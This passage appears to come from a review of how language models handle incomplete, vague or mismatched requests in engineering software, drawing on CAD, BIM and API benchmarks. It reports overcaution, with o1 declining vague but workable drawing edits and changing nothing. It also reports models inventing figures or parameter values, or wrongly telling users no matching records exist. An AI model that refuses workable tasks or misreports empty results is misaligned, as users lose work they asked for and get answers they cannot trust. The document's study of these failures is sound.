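A script that doesn't run scores 0. A script that runs gets 30 points if every function call has its required arguments in the right format, and up to 70 points for six components of equal weight. Five of these, including the choice of function and the definition of its arguments, use the formula

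(TP − FP)/(TP + FN) × 70/6.

TP is the number of items the script got right, FN is the number of required items it missed, and FP is the number of unrequested items it added. A script that defines three of four required arguments correctly and adds one unwanted argument gets (3 − 1)/4, or half the credit for that component. The sixth component, plan execution, measures how much the whole sequence of operations on each object overlaps with the reference.

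### The scores

All six language models in the original test date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced them. These are their average scores out of 100:

| Language model | Complete | Incomplete | Precise | Vague | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 81.4 | 82.4 | 89.8 | 74.0 | 81.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.0 | 70.5 | 81.2 | 71.4 | 76.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.7 | 69.4 | 79.3 | 72.9 | 76.1 |
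| Qwen2.5-72B | 84.5 | 65.1 | 76.2 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| GPT-4o | 79.6 | 69.4 | 79.5 | 69.5 | 74.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.0 | 60.4 | 73.5 | 67.8 | 70.7 |

Missing information lowered the scores of five models by 10 to 21 points, while o1's score rose by one point. Vague values lowered the scores of all six models, and o1 lost the most, almost 16 points. Language style made much less difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about four points higher on unstructured instructions than on structured ones, and the other models' scores changed by less than 1.5 points.

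Both of o1's unusual results arose because it readily logged instructions as incomplete, which was correct when information was missing but wrong when a value was only vague. In one published example, the instruction was to rotate one table counterclockwise by "a noticeable angle" and shrink another by "a slight amount". The direction of each change was clear and the prompt let the model choose the magnitudes, but o1 logged both tasks as incomplete and changed nothing.

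The same tendency affects the scores for complete instructions, because half of those instructions contain vague values. Qwen2.5-72B ranked first on them and o1 only fourth. Half of the precise instructions lack necessary information, so no column shows how the models did on instructions that were both complete and precise.

The averages also understate how badly some models handled missing information. Llama 3 defined 74.1% of arguments correctly on complete instructions but only 15.4% on incomplete ones, and Qwen2.5 fell from 75.7% to 24.2%. Their total scores fell far less, partly because 30 of the 100 points require only that the calls run. Instructions with several objects reduce the drop further, because when only one object lacks a value, a model that never logs anything can still earn marks on the others. Even o1, whose total held steady, fell from 59.7% to 35.9% on plan execution,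 so its scripts contained more mistakes of detail when something was missing.

### Placeholders, copied words and unwanted questions

When a value was vague, the models' most common error was to copy the description into the script as though it were the value. For example, an instruction that asked for a "general font color" produced a line setting the font colour to "general color". Models also inserted placeholders for vague and missing values. The prompt had told them to estimate vague values where the rules allowed it and to log missing ones. Li and colleagues report that the models followed these rules in some tasks but ignored them in many others, although the prompts repeated them.

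When instructions were incomplete, the models tended either to insert a placeholder or to ask the user for the missing information. Both were counted as wrong because the reference answer was a call to the logging function. In an office, however, a placeholder can end up on a drawing that goes to a building site, while asking leaves the drawing unchanged and alerts the engineer to what is missing.

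Li and colleagues defend the rule on practical grounds, since nobody is at the screen to answer questions in their workflow, and a person can read the same question in the log when inspecting the file later. An automated system does need a model that follows this instruction, so ignoring it is a real failure. But the low scores on incomplete instructions combine models that missed the gap with models that noticed it and reported it in the wrong way, so GPT-4o's 69.4 does not measure how often it noticed that something was missing. The penalty for o1's caution is open to a similar objection, since many engineers would rather see "a noticeable angle" in a log than have a program pick the angle.

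### Later models on the same test

*DrafterBench fixed trajectories* is a dataset of replies and scores on a corrected version of the benchmark. It covers 30 model configurations, some of which are the same model with and without extended reasoning. The models include GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, all from 2025. The dataset gives a score for every task but no averages, so it does not directly update the table above.

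The dataset's preview lists 29 results for the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 on adding tables to drawings. The model averaged 93 out of 100 on the 13 complete instructions and 84 on the 16 incomplete ones. It got full marks on seven of the complete instructions and none of the incomplete ones. This is a tiny sample of one task type, but it suggests that the gap between complete and incomplete instructions had narrowed but not closed. Grading may account for some of the remaining gap. One instruction specified the column widths and font of a new table but not its contents. DeepSeek-R1 logged the instruction as incomplete, as the rules require, but scored only 84, perhaps because its log entry differed from the reference.

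The corrected labels are not entirely reliable either. One task labeled "precise" asks for row heights to be adjusted "suitably", and one labeled "vague" contains no vague wording. *AgentSuite*, a benchmark-auditing project whose name also appears on the dataset, found that flawed tasks can change the results of model evaluations.

### Results from 2026

The most relevant recent evidence comes from building engineering. In *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), practitioners contributed eight projects they had already completed, with deliverables such as calibrated energy models and optimised control schedules. Each contributor first described the project as completely as they could, as if briefing a co-worker. A language model then rated the description as clear, vague or missing under each of seven headings: the objective, the inputs, the software environment, reproducibility, the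 deliverables, the method of evaluation and the rules for retrying. It questioned the contributor until all seven were clear, which produced a second, structured version of the request.

Six models from the Claude 5.5 and GPT-5.6 families attempted both the engineers' own requests and the structured versions. They averaged 27 out of 100 on the engineers' requests and succeeded in 5% of runs, compared with 75 and 76% on the structured versions. The gaps in the engineers' requests are more realistic than those in tests that delete details from a finished specification, because these engineers were trying to be complete and still left things out. Current models evidently can't make up for everything a capable engineer forgets to mention.

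Some of the 48-point gain, however, reflects knowledge of how the work would be graded. The structured request also states the required file formats and the scoring rubric, with its weights and pass marks. A model that did sound engineering but delivered the wrong file would fail on the first request and could pass on the structured one. The comparison doesn't separate this effect from the effect of supplying missing engineering information. With eight projects, a few badly worded requests could also change the average considerably.

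Jiang and colleagues then added the contributors' expert advice to the structured requests, including recommended procedures, intermediate checks and common mistakes. This did not consistently improve the results and sometimes made them worse. Writing down the practices that experienced engineers usually leave unstated therefore does not reliably help. But this advice was optional guidance on method, and a binding rule about where to save a file may well be easier to follow.

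*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of different gaps in instructions. It uses 48 general computer tasks, such as producing reports from access logs, each written in a full version and six defective versions. Each defective version makes the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or missing. The constraints are rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it must not open. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, attempted each version three times in each of four agent programs, a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeded only if it completed the intended task and broke none of the rules.

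Missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did for goals, context and constraints. The same was true of five of the six models in *DrafterBench*, all except o1. With a defective goal, the share of completed tasks was 57.2 percentage points lower than with the full version, in part because some agents stopped to ask for information they never received. With defective context, agents used an average of 66,600 extra tokens per run without improving success.

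Defective constraints reduced completion by only 2.1 points but reduced the share of runs that complied with the rules by 73.0 points. The test's design causes part of this drop, because it scores agents on rules they may never have seen and gives them tools that break those rules. A real office creates similar conditions when it leaves its practices unwritten. The software can overwrite an original drawing as easily as it can save a new one, and a model that hasn't been given the office's rule has no reason to save a copy instead.

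## Asking the user, assuming a value or stopping

A language model that detects a gap in an instruction can ask the user, apply a recorded default, infer the value from the design, log the gap and skip the task, or refuse the request. The best choice depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong, how serious the mistake would be, and whether anyone is available to answer.

### Five responses to a gap

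*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) contrasts asking with guessing, using a request for an Abaqus simulation of a cube under compression that gives no size, material or load. Without an asking stage, a model immediately wrote a 193-line script for a steel cube 10 mm wide, squeezed by 0.5 mm. Each value is ordinary, but together they produce an unrealistic stress. A 5% strain in elastic steel with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa means a stress of about 10,000 MPa, at least 25 times what ordinary structural steel can take before it deforms permanently. An elastic calculation would still finish and return a number. With the asking stage, the model first sent the user seven numbered queries, several of which stated an assumption to confirm, such as that the bottom face is fully fixed and cannot spread sideways.

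A recorded default is a value chosen and written down in advance, so the same request gets the same value every time. *CFD Forge* (Oza, Johnson and Barati Farimani, 2026) describes a system for OpenFOAM that uses recorded defaults for one type of flow, over a forward-facing step. The language model must leave unstated fields empty, and ordinary code fills them with the defaults for that flow.

A default can still be wrong for the job. *DED-Agent* (Song, Dai and Cheng, 2026) tests a system that uses Grok 4.6 for thermal simulations of a metal 3D-printing process. The system takes missing values from a material database or documented defaults, flags each one as an assumption, and asks the user only when no default is safe, for example when the position of a temperature sensor is unclear. For one stainless-steel wall, the predicted temperatures were off by 9.13% when the prompt specified everything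 and by 13.12% when the system had to assume several process parameters.

DED-Agent then adjusts its heat-source parameters to match measured temperatures, which cut the error to between 0.9% and 2.5% on the simple and medium builds. But this kind of fitting can hide a wrong default. In the system's heat formula, laser power appears only when multiplied by the fraction the metal absorbs. Suppose the true values are 800 W and 0.40, and the system assumes 640 W. The fit then returns an absorption of 0.50, and the temperatures match even though both values are wrong. The flag on the assumed power would be the only sign of the problem.

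Inferring a value from the design takes none of the user's time. For example, a model can give a new door the same height as the other doors on its storey, which is a good guess unless the new door is needed because the others were too low. *DrafterBench* requires logging and skipping when details are missing, which leaves the decision to whoever reviews the file. Refusal is for requests that can't be completed by filling in a missing value. CFD Forge, for instance, stops if a request involves physics outside the types of flow it handles.

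### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule covers the choice between asking and assuming: ask if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that the assumed value is wrong, L is the cost of that error, and c is the cost of asking. The numbers below are invented for illustration. They measure every cost in minutes of an engineer's time and put the cost of a question at two minutes.

| Missing value | Chance the assumption is wrong | Cost of the error | Expected loss | Decision |
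|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font of a note | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | Assume |
| Insulation thickness in a wall | 40% | 30 | 12 | Ask |
| Direction of a load in a simulation | 2% | 1,440 (three working days) | 28.8 | Ask |

The model is most likely to get the font wrong, but the font is the value least worth asking about. A rule based only on confidence would give it the highest priority. A model told to ask whenever it is less than 90% sure would ask about the font and the insulation but not about the load.

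Decision theorists have used a more general version of this rule since the 1960s. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) apply it to language models in *Value of Information*. They define the value of a question as the expected result of the best action after the answer minus that of the best action now, and the model asks only if this value exceeds c. If the user always answers correctly, the value is p × L. If the user would give the wrong insulation thickness 10% of the time, the question saves (0.4 − 0.1) × 30 = 9 minutes instead of 12, and if the user doesn't know the thickness either, asking saves nothing.

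Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both since superseded, on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one test, which combined guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a disease, worth 10, the method scored 14.14 and the best confidence threshold scored 11.49. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar result, with greater task success and fewer questions.

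The researchers set the payoffs in the guessing and diagnosis tests. An engineering interface has no preset payoffs, and the model can't easily estimate L from the user's sentence, because the harm from a wrong load depends on what people later do with the simulation. A company could instead list the values that a model must never assume, as *Consequence-guided clarification* did for load direction and the amount of material.

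### Gaps that the model doesn't notice

The rule only helps if the model notices the gap. If it does so with probability n, the expected cost is

n × c + (1 − n) × p × L.

For the insulation thickness, this comes to 2 minutes if the model always detects the missing value, 3 minutes if it does so nine times in ten, 7 minutes if it does so half the time, and 12 minutes if it never asks.

Recent tests suggest that models find it harder to notice when they need to ask a question than to phrase it. In *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate phones, agents phrased their questions almost perfectly but often failed to recognise that they needed to ask one. *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare* (2026) tested six models that made tool calls for a medical assistant. The models scored between 50% and 91% on 34 requests that lacked a required argument.

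The same tests show a drawback of caution. Gemma MoE, one of the two models that scored 91% on those requests, scored only 71% when it had to reuse a value from earlier in the conversation, while two less cautious models scored 95%. A model that asks readily will sometimes ask for information the user has already given.

*When2Call* (2025) also tests requests with missing arguments, but as a multiple-choice question. The model chooses between calling the tool, asking for more information, saying that it can't answer, and answering directly. Because asking is one of the listed options, the test may overstate how often a model would ask unprompted.

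### ProCAD: clarifying before drawing

The most detailed engineering experiment on clarification is ProCAD, released in February 2026 and described in *Clarify Before You Draw*. It divides the work between two agents, both fine-tuned from the small open model Qwen2.5-7B. In one example, a request for a 200 × 160 plate with four holes gives the holes a radius of 8 in the description but 10 in the build instructions.

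1. The clarifying agent reads the request and either accepts it or asks. Here it asked, "For the circular through-holes, should the radius be 8 or 10?"
2. The user answers. In principle, the exchange could go on for many rounds, but ProCAD sends all its questions in one message and accepts after the reply.
3. The clarifying agent rewrites the request as a complete and consistent specification.
4. The coding agent turns the specification into a program in CadQuery, a Python library for building CAD models, and the program produces the shape.

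The stated objective is to maximise

R = −CD(y) − λC(h).

CD(y) is the Chamfer distance between the shape that program y produces and the correct shape. To calculate it, a computer samples points on both surfaces and averages the distance from each point to the nearest one on the other surface. Many versions square the distances before averaging. C(h) is the burden of the conversation h, such as the number of rounds, the amount of text or the waiting time. The weight λ sets how much geometric accuracy one unit of burden is worth. A question is therefore worth asking if it is expected to reduce the Chamfer distance by more than λ times the burden it adds. This is the earlier rule with geometric error in place of minutes.

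However, the training doesn't use this formula. The clarifying agent learned by imitating about 6,000 examples, some with questions and some without, so λ never needed a value. It learned to ask about every defect of the kinds in its examples and was never taught to weigh the consequences.

Chamfer distance is also a poor measure of how serious an engineering error is. The walls of the four holes make up about 5% of the plate's surface, so a 2 mm error in their radius barely changes the average. With that error, though, the bolts may not fit.

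### The effect of asking

The test compared single models, which wrote code directly from the request, with pairs made up of a clarifying agent and a coding agent. In the table, Chamfer distances are multiplied by 1,000, and "invalid" is the share of samples that failed to produce a usable shape. The last column is another model's rating, from 0 to 1, of how well the clarifying agent handled the request.

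| Clarifying agent | Coding agent | Mean CD | Median CD | Invalid | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cadrille | 55.43 | 44.92 | 20.7% | – |
| None | Qwen2.5-7B | 10.94 | 1.03 | 68.2% | – |
| None | GPT-4o-mini | 12.58 | 0.78 | 28.7% | – |
| None | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.80 | 0.19 | 14.6% | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.56 | 0.33 | 4.5% | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.98 | 0.14 | 7.5% | 0.78 |
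| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.10 | 0.09 | 4.8% | 0.93 |
| ProCAD | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.85 | 0.08 | 4.0% | 0.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ProCAD | 11.68 | 0.33 | 4.1% | 0.66 |
| GPT-4o-mini | ProCAD | 9.38 | 0.12 | 3.3% | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | ProCAD | 2.69 | 0.08 | 2.3% | 0.91 |
| ProCAD | ProCAD | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.9% | 0.93 |

The two rows that use only Claude Sonnet 4.5 come closest to isolating the effect of asking. When Claude worked alone, its mean distance was 7.80 and 14.6% of its output was invalid. When it asked for clarification before writing the code, its mean distance was 3.10 and 4.8% of its output was invalid. The fully trained system did better still, with a mean distance of 0.63 and 0.9% invalid output.

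The improvement in accuracy probably comes from asking questions. With Claude as the coding agent in both cases, the mean distance was 11.56 when the weak Qwen model handled clarification and 3.10 when Claude did. The median was already low without questions, so clarification helped mainly by preventing badly wrong shapes, which were a minority.

But most of the drop in invalid output must have another cause. Claude alone still produced 12.9% invalid output on 1,000 requests with no defects, so defects can explain only a small part of the 14.6%. Pairing Claude with the Qwen clarifier also cut the invalid share to 4.5%, although Qwen resolved far fewer defects. Something else about the two-stage arrangement, perhaps the restated specification, seems to help the coding agent write programs that run.

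### Why the gain may be smaller in practice

ProCAD made the defective requests by having GPT-5-mini remove or contradict dimensions in good ones. It kept only those that made its own coding agent's result at least ten times less accurate, so the test contains no harmless gaps like those in some of the topology tasks in the previous section. The gain per question would be smaller on ordinary requests, where some gaps don't matter.

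The share of defective requests also affects the averages. The caption of the results table describes all 2,469 test requests as ambiguous, but a breakdown in the same paper lists 1,000 as unambiguous, 1,065 as missing one or two dimensions and 404 as containing conflicts. About 40% needed no question. Including them makes the test fairer, because it penalises agents that ask unnecessarily, but the table's averages then cover unambiguous requests as well as ambiguous ones.

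The simulated user is a bigger limitation. GPT-5-mini played the user and had the original, correct specification, so it could answer any clear question correctly. ProCAD did about equally well when Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user, but this only shows that it can handle different phrasing, since both simulated users knew the answer. A real architect might reply "whatever is standard" or give a number that conflicts with another dimension.

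Studies outside engineering confirm that simulated users are easier to work with than real people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when a conversation went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate on retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user.

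### Too few questions, too many, or the wrong ones

ProCAD's agent ended with a wrong or incomplete specification in 12.3% of test cases, and in 99.4% of those it had asked fewer questions than it needed. It succeeded on 98.2% of requests with one defect but only 77.1% of those with two. If it spotted each defect independently, it would succeed on about 96% of requests with two, so finding one defect seems to make it more likely to miss the other.

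As a clarifying agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 both asked unnecessary questions and missed necessary ones. For the plate with four holes, it found the conflicting radius but also asked the user to confirm hole positions that the request had already given. When a request for a cylinder omitted the radius, it asked nothing. Unnecessary questions appeared in 16% of its failures.

A further experiment used requests with several defects and kept Claude as the clarifying agent while changing the rules for asking. Sending all questions at once resolved 77.8% of the defects, and asking one per round resolved 74.0% after three rounds. Limiting the agent to a single question resolved 61.0% and raised the mean Chamfer distance from 1.87 to 4.07. Requiring at least one follow-up question raised the share resolved only to 81.0% and took nearly three times as long, even with a simulated user who replied within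 seconds. For CAD requests, asking every question in one message is probably best.

Asking more questions doesn't help if they are about the wrong things. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine current models on 74 web tasks, such as booking a stay. Simulated users described each task in their own words and often left out details. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of these concerned a requirement the user had omitted. When the researchers forced GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its average completion on these requests went from 43.4% to 42.1%.

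This is partly because missing information wasn't the main problem. Only 17.1% of the runs that lost points did so purely because the user had never mentioned a requirement. In 59.9%, the agent acted on what the user had said and still got something wrong. Asking the user questions can't fix that kind of error, which was also the main one in *BIM-Edit*.

### Users check less after answering questions

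None of these tests measure how answering a question affects the user. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people each judged an assistant's answers to three everyday problems, such as buying a smart lock. Two of the three answers broke a requirement shown on the screen. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, which the assistant's answers always respected.

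The people who had answered questions were more satisfied but less careful. They spent an average of 55 seconds reading each answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group, and accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39%. A faulty answer might, for example, recommend a lock that the person could install themselves, as they had asked, but with delivery in two weeks when the deadline was one week. The people who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else.

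Similarly, an architect who has just told the interface how thick a wall's insulation should be, and sees that thickness in the result, may be less likely to notice that the insulation is on the wrong side. Suppose there is a 10% chance of some other error in the result, and asking a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to accept it. In the earlier illustration, this adds 0.1 × 0.13 × 30 ≈ 0.4 minutes to the expected time lost by asking the insulation question. For the load question, where an error loses 1,440 minutes, it adds about 19 minutes, which cancels most of the benefit of asking. Participants were shopping and planning trips, so the effect may well be smaller for engineers who are responsible for the result. But an interface that asks questions still needs a separate check of the finished design.

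### When nobody is there to answer

Asking the user is much more disruptive when language models work overnight or several at a time. A question at 6 p.m. can halt a run until morning, and some agents in *AM-Bench* never got a reply.

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) analyses the case of one person who supervises several agents. When a value is missing, an agent can search old records for it, continue with work that doesn't depend on it, or ask. Searching becomes less worthwhile with every failure. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the records contain the value, and each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of succeeding. That chance falls to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. At some point, the agent should stop searching and ask.

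An agent with plenty of other work can benefit from asking earlier, because the person can reply while the agent keeps working. The best order for answering depends on all the waiting questions, since each answer delays the others. In simulated sets of three or four tasks, a policy that accounts for this cut total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three common rules. The analysis assumes that any value found in the records is correct, which is doubtful in engineering. For example, the insulation thickness from an earlier project may have been right only for that building's climate.

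Flagging assumptions in unattended work makes errors easier to catch and fix, though not less likely. A reviewer who sees "100 mm, assumed" can correct the value in a minute, before other work depends on it. If a simulation is quick to run and has two plausible load directions, the system can also run both and let the engineer choose afterwards.

It is best to settle values before the user leaves if getting them wrong would have serious consequences. But a long list of questions at the start is tiresome and may include details that turn out not to matter. MarkovSim is designed to ask only for what it needs to plan the simulation, such as the geometry, materials, loads and supports, and to leave finer details for later questions. This works well if the engineer stays available. The system produced an acceptable result in 16 of its 18 test runs, but the engineer in every run was another language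 model, Claude Opus 4.8, which was always available to reply.

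## When the user and the software use different names

A complete and precise request can still fail because the software stores the information under a different name. For example, someone who asks about a wall's soundproofing needs the IFC property AcousticRating. A semantic mismatch is a difference between what a user's term means and what the software's nearest term, object or value means. When the mismatch is in a name, the search usually finds nothing, and the user can't tell from the empty list whether the building has no matching wall or the query used the wrong word.

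### Four kinds of mismatch

Synonyms are the easiest mismatches to resolve, because language models can recognise most of them, even across languages. *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* (Hellin, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that matched "outer walls" to the German term in one building model and identified the Norwegian "kjeller" as a basement in another.

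A single word can also cover several object types. "Wall" may mean IfcWall, IfcWallStandardCase (a variant for walls of constant thickness) or IfcCurtainWall (a façade hung on the structure, often glass). In *IFCMemoryBench*, Du, Mazza and colleagues (2026) instruct their agent to search for both IfcWall and IfcWallStandardCase, because some versions of IFC divide walls between the two. Conversely, sanitary fixtures and fire suppression outlets often share the class IfcFlowTerminal in the older IFC2x3 version, and only a linked type definition tells them apart.

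The third kind is one concept under several property names. Hellin and colleagues found door widths under Width, Rough Width, NominalWidth and Breite (B), although IFC has had a standard attribute, OverallWidth, since its earliest versions. A rough width is also normally the width of the opening, which is larger than the door. Even the standard has two names for fire resistance. Walls and doors have FireRating, while buildingSMART's *FireResistanceRating* applies to fire dampers and is measured in hours. Revit calls its parameter "Fire Rating", with a space, according to Autodesk's *ParameterTypeId.FireRating Property*.

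Properties with similar names can also describe different things. A wall's SurfaceSpreadOfFlame describes how flames move across its surface, while buildingSMART's FlammabilityRating applies to coverings and its FireProtectionClass applies to the whole building. A user who asks for "fireproof walls" could mean a high FireRating, Combustible set to false, or Compartmentation set to true.

Finally, offices and countries name things differently. In one file from the tests by Hellin and colleagues, the second level is named "OK OG2". National practice can also change what a standard property means. digiGO's *Fire Safety*, guidance for Dutch construction projects, uses FireRating for resistance to fire penetration and spread. Dutch rules apply that resistance between two spaces, so the value isn't always the rating of the wall itself.

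One short question can involve several of these mismatches. To answer "What is the width of door 1?" from a German ArchiCAD file, an agent has to work out that door 1 is "Tuer 001", look in a property set called ArchiCADProperties, and read the value of Breite.

### A query that finds nothing

Suppose a user asks for "external walls with a two-hour fire rating". buildingSMART's *Pset_WallCommon*, the standard set of wall properties, has a property for each condition. IsExternal is a Boolean, either true or false. FireRating is a label, defined only as a rating given under the national fire safety classification. NIBS's *IfcLabel* limits a label to 255 characters but doesn't list accepted values, so "2HR", "REI 120" and "see drawing" are all valid under the schema.

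REI 120 is a European class. It means that the wall keeps carrying its load (R), holds back flames (E) and limits the heat passing through (I) for 120 minutes. A wall that carries no load has no R, so its class would be EI 120. An American office might write "2HR". Now suppose that a building model combines files from several offices and contains these invented walls:

| Wall | IsExternal | FireRating | Type name |
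|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | REI 120 | Concrete 200 |
| 2 | true | 2HR | Block 8 in |
| 3 | true | EI 120 | Infill panel |
| 4 | true | (empty) | Exterior brick (2-hr) |
| 5 | (missing) | REI 120 | Concrete 200 |
| 6 | true | REI 60 | Timber frame |

A language model could write the following query, using the Python library IfcOpenShell:

```
get = ifcopenshell.util.element.get_pset
result = [w for w in ifc.by_type("IfcWall")
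          if get(w, "Pset_WallCommon", "IsExternal")
          and get(w, "Pset_WallCommon", "FireRating") == "2 hours"]
```

This script returns an empty list because no wall in the file has a rating spelled "2 hours". Its class and property names are all correct, and it runs without an error. A model that accepts the result will tell the user that the building has no walls with a two-hour rating, when it has at least three and probably five.

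With the text changed to "2HR", the script finds only wall 2, and with "REI 120" it finds only wall 1. Either result is arguably worse than an empty list, since a user who gets one wall has less reason to suspect that others are missing. Every version misses wall 5 because nobody recorded whether it is external, and the script treats a missing value as false.

A looser query can return too much. If the script searched all objects instead of only walls, it could also return coverings such as cladding, which have their own IsExternal and FireRating properties according to buildingSMART's documentation.

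### When software rejects a wrong term

The most detailed evidence on how often wrong terms fail silently comes from general commercial APIs, not engineering software. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested services that supply data such as company records and car listings. One people-search API writes the range 51 to 200 employees as "51,200". A search for the seniority "vp" at companies of that size returned 28,417 people. Changing "vp" to "vice_president" returned none. Writing the range as "51-200" returned 160,884, the same number as with no size limit, so the server had ignored the filter. All these calls reported success.

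To find such failures automatically, the researchers compared three calls for each parameter: one without the parameter, one with a valid value, and one with an altered value, such as a synonym or different punctuation. If the altered call returns the same results as the call without the parameter, the server has dropped the filter. If the altered call returns nothing but the call with the valid value returns results, the server hasn't recognised the term.

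Of the 219 altered calls scored, across 27 vendors, the servers still interpreted 47 correctly. The outcome of the other 172 depended on how the API stated its rules. When the schema had a rule that a program could check, such as a list of accepted values or a numeric range, all 111 altered calls produced an error. When the rule appeared only in a description written for people, 44 of 61 calls failed silently.

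All the calls went through Monid, a company that provides access to many vendors' APIs through one account, and Monid's validator produced 110 of the 111 errors before the requests reached the vendors. A validator with a list of accepted values rejects anything else, so the first figure mainly confirms that the validator worked. The 44 silent failures are more informative because they show what the vendors' servers did with requests that had passed validation.

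All four authors disclose in the paper that they are affiliated with Monid, and the result of 111 out of 111 reflects well on its product. In a separate audit that did not depend on Monid's service, only 15.2% of 721,320 parameters in 2,501 public API descriptions had any rule that a program could check.

The error messages also differed. Monid's validator named the parameter that was wrong and listed its accepted values, which gives a language model the information to correct the call. The vendors' messages indicated only that the input was invalid.

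### Listing the accepted terms in the schema

Li and colleagues then gave ordinary requests to 12 language models, including Grok 4.6 and the older Llama 3.3. They focused on three parameters of one API, none of which had a list of values in its schema. For two of them, the description wrote out the accepted terms, and the models failed silently in 9 of 178 attempts. For the third, a person's department, the description gave just one of the 18 accepted terms, "executive", as an example, and the models failed in all 88 attempts. A natural guess such as "human_resources" returned nothing because the vendor's term was "hr".

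Adding the accepted terms to the schema as a list reduced the failures to 0 of 89. Some of those calls may still have been wrong, because the test cannot detect a call that returns plausible but incorrect rows. One task asked for engineers, but the vocabulary that the researchers recovered by trial and error has no term for engineering. Unless they missed one, a model using the list had to choose another term, such as "it".

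*SilentProbe* calls this kind of weakened request a semantic downgrade. The clearest case involved a car-search API whose description listed "used or new". When asked for certified pre-owned cars, the models chose "used" in all 23 attempts, although the API also accepted "cpo". Adding the full list of accepted values to the schema fixed this case because the API already had the right term.

Models rarely recovered from an empty result. In 11 of the 94 runs that ended with no rows, the model tried another value, but never successfully. One model tried "information security", then "security", then "cybersecurity", but the accepted term was "it". Models concluded that no such people existed in 41% of the 94 runs and invented a figure in 12%.

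Some models also filled in parameters whose values they could not have known. When the researchers exposed all 20 of an API's parameters, two models did this in every call, for example by filling in a pagination cursor, a code that only the server can issue. Five other models never did. One model entered "*" in every field, a wildcard that the API doesn't document. The calls contained 5.4 parameters on average, but the task needed only three. Offering only those three solved the problem. For the same reason, a tool for finding fire-rated walls should probably offer two or three fields instead of all 11 properties in Pset_WallCommon.

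### How far the finding carries over to IFC

Like the department parameter, FireRating is free text with no list of accepted values. IFC can restrict a property to a fixed list, as it does for Status in the same set, whose values include New, Existing, Demolish and Temporary. A worldwide list of fire ratings would be hard to agree on because each country has its own classes, but a project can set its own list in an Information Delivery Specification, a machine-readable statement of the data the project requires. The specification could limit FireRating to REI 60, REI 90 and REI 120, for example, and a checking program could then reject files that contain any other rating.

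For existing files, an interface could read the values that are already there and put them into the tool's schema before the language model sees the request:

```
"fire_rating": {
  "type": "array",
  "items": { "enum": ["REI 120", "2HR", "EI 120", "REI 60",
                      "not recorded", "none of these"] } }
```

The model can then select the three values that mean two hours. The last option reduces the risk of a semantic downgrade, because the model can choose it when nothing else on the list fits. A fire engineer would still have to decide whether an American two-hour wall meets a European requirement, since the tests differ.

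The *SilentProbe* percentages apply less well when everyone uses the same public standard, because models then don't need a list. On two further vendors' APIs, the researchers recorded no silent empty results in 355 tool calls, partly because every model already knew language codes such as "en". Models also know the common fire classes, but they can't know in advance which one a particular file uses.

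Second, the customers of a commercial API can't see its full vocabulary, whereas an agent with an IFC file can list every value in it, so recovery should be much more common than 0 in 11. The cause of the failure still applies, because comparing a reasonable guess with free text gives an empty result in either kind of system. There seems to be no equivalent test of engineering software, so the rate there is unknown.

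### Searching property definitions by meaning

A list of values helps only after the model has found the right property. IFC defines several thousand properties and quantities, too many to include in every prompt. Lamsal and Zlatanova, in *Query2Property* (2026), describe a way to select a few candidates with text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It works as follows:

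1. A program takes each property's name, description and applicable object types from the IFC documentation and joins them into one text.
2. An embedding model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, turns each text into a list of 1,024 numbers, or vector.
3. The same model turns the user's question into a vector q.
4. The program scores each property vector v by its cosine similarity to the question, S = (q · v)/(|q||v|), which is higher when the two vectors point in more similar directions.
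5. The properties with the highest scores go into the language model's prompt, and the model writes the database query.

The researchers wrote 55 test questions and paired them with expected properties. The right property ranked first for 48 questions (87.3%) and in the top three for all 55. "How fire-resistant is wall W1?" correctly led to the wall's FireRating, although the question doesn't contain the word "rating".

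The seven misses were mostly close. For "Is column C1 a load-bearing column?", a property of posts scored 0.7839 and the correct property scored 0.7761. For a question about a beam's fire rating, the top result was a property for the spread of flame on slabs. In three of the seven cases, including these two, the top result belonged to a different kind of object, so a filter on object type would have removed it. Adding a sample question to the correct property's text also fixed the column example, but the sample was very similar to the test question.

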